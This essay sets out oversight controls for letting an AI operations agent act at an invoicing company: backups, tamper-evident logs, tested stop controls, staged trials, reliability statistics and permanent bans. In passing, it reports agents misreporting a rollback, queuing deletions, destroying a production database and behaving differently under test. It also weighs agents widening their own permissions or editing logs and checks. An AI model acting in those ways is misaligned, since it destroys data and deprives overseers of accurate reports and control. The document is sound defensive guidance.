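Backups need a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot open. Storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period, say 30 days, also protects them if an administrator's password leaks. The time between backups determines how much the company can lose. At 24,000 invoices a day, hourly backups put about 1,000 invoices at risk on average, and daily backups put all 24,000 at risk. Engineers should regularly restore a backup on a spare system, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

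The agent also must not be able to edit its logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. The server that receives each command should write the log entry, since an agent's own account can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Each entry should include the command, the permission behind it, the model version and the result.

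A common way to reveal tampering is to store in each log entry a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The company has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere, or an intruder could hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints.

For coding agents that merge and deploy on their own, *Soei* (2026) proposes a signed record of where each piece of software came from and a log from which engineers can replay the agent's work. Those records would also help an auditor find out who approved a release.

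### A stop control that somebody has tested

Commands an agent has already sent may keep running after its program is closed. The Anthropic agent that tried to kill processes had also queued deletions, which could have gone ahead after the agent stopped. A stop control therefore has to block new commands, cancel queued ones and revoke the agent's credentials. Google's "Red Button" covers part of this by pausing actions in progress and blocking new ones.

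Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also cause harm. If it has moved three of nine servers to a new version, an abrupt halt leaves two versions running. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, calls for rollback and secure decommissioning as well as kill switches, so that staff can restore the last known safe state. Tallam's design also allows gentler interventions, such as pausing an agent, narrowing its permissions or changing the details of a command.

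To test the stop control, the company could have an agent start a long repair on a staging system and ask an engineer who did not build the control to stop the repair. The engineer should measure the time until the last command ends and check the system's state. Quarterly drills would be reasonable, with some held while the network is overloaded, because somebody is likely to need the control then.

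An agent can also watch for its own mistakes. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for harm after an agent acts, repairs the damage, ends the task and writes a rule to prevent the same mistake. In tests with three kinds of agent, the system detected more than 90% of incidents. It is useful as an extra check, but it could still miss nearly one incident in ten, and the same agent judges whether something has gone wrong.

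No stop control would have saved PocketOS's database, because the deletion took nine seconds. Engineers can stop a slow series of mistakes, but they need permissions and caps to protect against damage that happens before they can react.

### Four stages of trial

LeadDev's *Your AI agent just blamed the network team. Now what?* (2026), by an engineer who has built diagnostic agents at a large company, recommends starting in shadow mode for at least 30 days. The agent investigates real incidents, but only its evaluators see the results. The invoicing company should record the agent's answer to each incident before an engineer posts hers in the incident chat, or the agent may copy it. At 20 incidents a week, 30 days would provide about 86 cases. Even if the agent got them all right, its true error rate could still be about 3.5%.

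Next, the agent proposes repairs and engineers carry them out. Approval rates can mislead at this stage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a reviewer might approve every database query, but only after correcting its tenant filter or target environment. The agent would have a 100% approval rate but still make serious errors if left alone. The company should count each material correction as a failure.

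In the third stage, the agent carries out a repair once a person has approved it. This stage is necessary because, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes, evidence that an agent can analyse a problem does not show that it can act alone. The agent may correctly choose a restart but apply it to the wrong copy, or report success too early. At this stage, an engineer is still watching and can see such errors.

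Finally, the agent acts alone within fixed bounds. The company could start with one service during working hours, when engineers can step in quickly, and extend the permission to nights later. The LeadDev article would require the team that owns each affected service to opt in to each type of repair. It reports that most of the organisations its author has worked with are still watching silently or using agents only to investigate.

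A person has to decide each promotion to a higher level of autonomy. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill and cannot promote itself. Every promotion needs both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, except the move out of silent observation, which needs only a person's authorisation. Raising a cap should also count as a promotion, because it lets the agent do something it could not do before.

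The same stages suit deployments. In shadow mode, the agent records whether it would have released each change, and the company compares those decisions with later reverts and outages. For data movement, the company can use invented tenants until the last stage.

### How much evidence is enough

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of failing on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

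(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the exact formula to assess automated controllers. In its example, 45 clean runs are needed to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence.

To show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 repairs, the invoicing company needs about 3,000 repairs without a failure. At 20 repairs a week, that takes nearly three years, and a single failure makes the wait much longer.

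| Failure rate to rule out | Runs with no failures | Weeks at 20 a week | Runs with one failure | Weeks at 20 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| 5% | 59 | 3 | 93 | 5 |
| 1% | about 300 | 15 | about 475 | 24 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 150 | about 4,750 | 237 |

The success rate to require depends on the cost of a mistake. In the earlier example, where a mistake cost $120,000, the agent had to be right more than 80% of the time, and 14 clean repairs would be enough to show that. If a mistake cost $3 million, the agent would have to be right more than 99% of the time, and showing that would take about 300 clean repairs. Reducing the cost of a mistake, with a tighter cap or a better backup, is often quicker than proving that mistakes are very rare.

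*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, explains that the rule also applies to subgroups. If an agent makes 1,200 clean restarts spread evenly over 12 services, each service has only 100, so the company can rule out only failure rates above about 3% for any one service. It may combine the services if they are similar enough, but it should decide that before seeing the results.

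A failure is counted only if someone detects it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who see no harm in a trial to ask how thoroughly and for how long the trial's investigators looked for it. A restart that loses an invoice may look successful until a customer complains at the end of the month. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly warns that a merged patch is not a success if engineers have to revert it after a production failure.

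### Runs that are not independent

The 3/*n* rule can make a repetitive record look much stronger than it is. Suppose 3,000 clean repairs cover only 50 situations, each repeated 60 times, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given situation. The company has tested only 50 cases, so the failure rate across new situations could still be about 6%, not 0.1%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates repeated attempts at one task from the selection of different tasks. Repeated attempts show how consistent the agent is on that task, but the company needs to test varied tasks to learn how the agent will handle new ones.

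Failures can also come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several causes in safety-critical software. Similar inputs may arrive together, an early failure may corrupt the software's internal state, or conditions may become steadily harder. All three could happen in one night at the invoicing company if a faulty release sets off ten alerts and the agent's first wrong repair makes the other nine harder to diagnose.

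Salako and Zhao show that assuming test runs are independent can make a reliability claim too optimistic, though in some cases the assumption is harmless. In some scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few, possibly because scattered failures suggest that the runs vary, while an unbroken run of successes could mean that testing covered only easy conditions.

Two agents that check each other may also fail together. If each misses 5% of dangerous releases and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25%, but if they always miss the same ones, the second agent adds nothing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measures dependence between agents' failures and proposes a statistical test of the whole system that does not assume independence. A company can apply the same idea by counting the dangerous releases that both agents miss, instead of multiplying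 their separate miss rates.

### When the model changes

A track record applies only to the agent that produced it, with the same model, instructions, tools and surroundings. Vendors replace models much faster than a company can collect 3,000 repairs. PocketOS's agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026, and by October researchers had tested Opus 5.5 on repairs. If the invoicing company restarted its count with each new model, it might never be able to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

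If most of the system has stayed the same, some of the old record should still count. Salako and Zhao cite earlier work on how evidence about an old system can support its replacement when there is good reason to think the new one is no worse. A higher score on a general benchmark is a weak reason for thinking so, because a model can improve overall and still get worse at one kind of repair.

The company could keep the old version in service and run the new one on the same incidents without letting it act. It would then test the new version on every incident that an earlier version got wrong, and require approval for its first few hundred repairs. Google already uses its nightly tests to decide whether to release a new version of an agent. If a vendor updates a model without notice, the company has no fixed version to evaluate and should not let the agent act alone on anything that could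 do serious damage.

### Rehearsed faults

Engineers can inject faults into a copy of the system instead of waiting for real outages. If they inject 40 a night, they can collect 3,000 runs in 75 nights. They can also create rare, dangerous cases on purpose. In the earlier example, one high-memory alert in 100 came from a service that was holding unsaved invoices. At 20 alerts a week, such a case would come up about once every five weeks, but engineers could rehearse 50 different versions of it in two nights.

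If the agent handles all 50 correctly, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 6%. Since the situation accounts for 1% of alerts, these failures should cause lost invoices in at most about 6 in 10,000 alerts (0.01 × 0.06). The company can therefore learn as much about this danger from 50 well-chosen rehearsals as from thousands of ordinary repairs.

That estimate depends on the 1% being right and on the copy behaving like production. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats sandbox evidence as specific to that environment. The six agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during testing. Engineers can rehearse only the dangers they have thought of. A company should use rehearsals to look for serious mistakes, then confirm with real incidents that the agent behaves the same way in production.

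### Taking a power back

Reducing an agent's autonomy should be easier than increasing it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, lets any team member demote an agent without formal approval and requires immediate demotion after a critical error. It also calls for demotion when nobody has enough time to check the agent's work. Malik's network agents can all be restricted to giving advice again if the overall failure rate spikes, and frequent overrides by engineers also trigger a review.

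The invoicing company might tolerate one failed restart in 20 and withdraw the power in any week when at least three of the agent's 20 restarts fail. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% would lose the power by bad luck in about 8% of weeks. If its failure rate jumped to 20%, it would have about a 79% chance of losing the power in the first week. The false alarms do little harm because engineers only have to approve restarts for a while. A waiting period before the agent gets the power back would stop it from switching between the two modes every few days.

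Waiting for failures to add up before withdrawing a permission is too slow when the harm is severe. If an agent discloses one customer record or loses one set of invoices, its permission should be suspended until engineers have found the cause and added the case to the rehearsals.

The company also needs people who can take over from the agent. If it has cut its on-call team because the agent handles most incidents, withdrawing the agent during a major outage could make the outage worse. It should schedule days when engineers repair everything themselves.

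### Three requests

The invoicing company's operations team first asks to let an agent restart a service that turns invoices into PDF files and stores no data. Most of the conditions are easy to meet. The token allows only a restart, the agent restarts one copy at a time so that the others keep working, and a third restart within an hour goes to an engineer. A mistaken restart does little harm, so a few weeks of approved restarts would provide enough evidence to grant the request.

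The main risk is that the service is not really stateless. Engineers should kill copies of it mid-job in staging and check that every PDF still arrives. If the service passes, the company can grant the power.

The next request is to let an agent change the format of the invoice database overnight, by splitting the tax field into national and local tax. A canary offers less protection than usual here because all the bakeries share the same tables, even if only 2% of them use the new code. Changing a table can also lock it and stop everyone from issuing invoices, so the database should abandon any step that takes more than a few seconds. Engineers can make the change safer by splitting it into five steps:

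1. Add two empty fields, which the current software ignores.
2. Release software that writes to both the old field and the new ones.
3. Fill in the new fields for older invoices.
4. Release software that reads the new fields but still writes to all three.
5. Delete the old field several weeks later.

The company can return to the earlier software at any point before the fifth step. But at one format change a month, collecting 300 clean runs would take 25 years, so the agent's record alone can't justify granting this permission. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* draws the same conclusion about any action too rare to produce enough evidence.

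The company should refuse the unattended version and have an engineer approve each step during the day. The pipeline can still make the change overnight, at a quiet hour.

The last request is to copy 40,000 invoices from one bakery's account to the account of another bakery that has bought the first. Such transfers are also too rare to establish a failure rate, but the company can check every record in this one. A fixed program can compare each record's owner with the signed request while the copy is still locked. It should stop the transfer if any owner doesn't match, or if any record is linked to a customer whom several bakeries share.

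A person should then approve the copying of data between tenants before it happens. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises clear approval points for higher-risk activities and calls human oversight critical where an action may affect sensitive information. If a support agent asked to copy a record between two unrelated bakeries to answer a question, the company should refuse, because neither bakery has agreed.

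### What should stay forbidden

Some actions would remove the safeguards that make an agent's other permissions acceptable. The strongest candidates for a permanent ban are widening the agent's own permissions, deleting backups, editing logs, disabling the stop control and changing the tests for promotion. A company can recover from a bad repair, but it may not be able to if the agent has also deleted the backups.

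The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say organisations should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, and AWS's agent will not alter its permissions boundary even with approval. Other sources describe conditions rather than bans. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a policy that requires fresh confirmation for every destructive operation, such as deleting a code branch, and LeadDev would always require human approval for changes to production firewall rules.

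A ban also has to cover indirect routes. Companies often store permission rules and backup schedules as files in a code repository. An agent that can merge and release its own changes could edit those files and widen its permissions through an ordinary deployment, so only people should be able to merge changes to them. The servers also have to be able to detect when an agent is acting, because a rule that applies only to agents won't stop one that uses an engineer's login. That is one reason Google gives agents their own identities.

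One argument against permanent bans is that agents and safeguards change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes denying unknown actions with serious consequences by default, but letting a company authorise them later, after evaluation. A ban can also leave a risky job to people who do it worse. If a full backup disk stops invoicing at 4 a.m., a tired engineer might delete the wrong backup, while a well-tested agent might choose correctly. Engineers may also get round an inconvenient ban by giving the agent an administrator's password.

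These are good reasons to review, every year or so, a ban on agents deleting backups. For now, the company loses little by keeping the ban, because a fixed program can delete expired backups on schedule and make room before the disk fills.

The ban on an agent widening its own permissions is different because better performance would not remove the reason for it. The company gathered its evidence while the agent worked within certain limits, so that evidence shows little about what the agent would do beyond them. If the agent needs wider access during an outage, it can request an emergency role that engineers have defined in advance, and a person or a separate program can decide whether to grant it.
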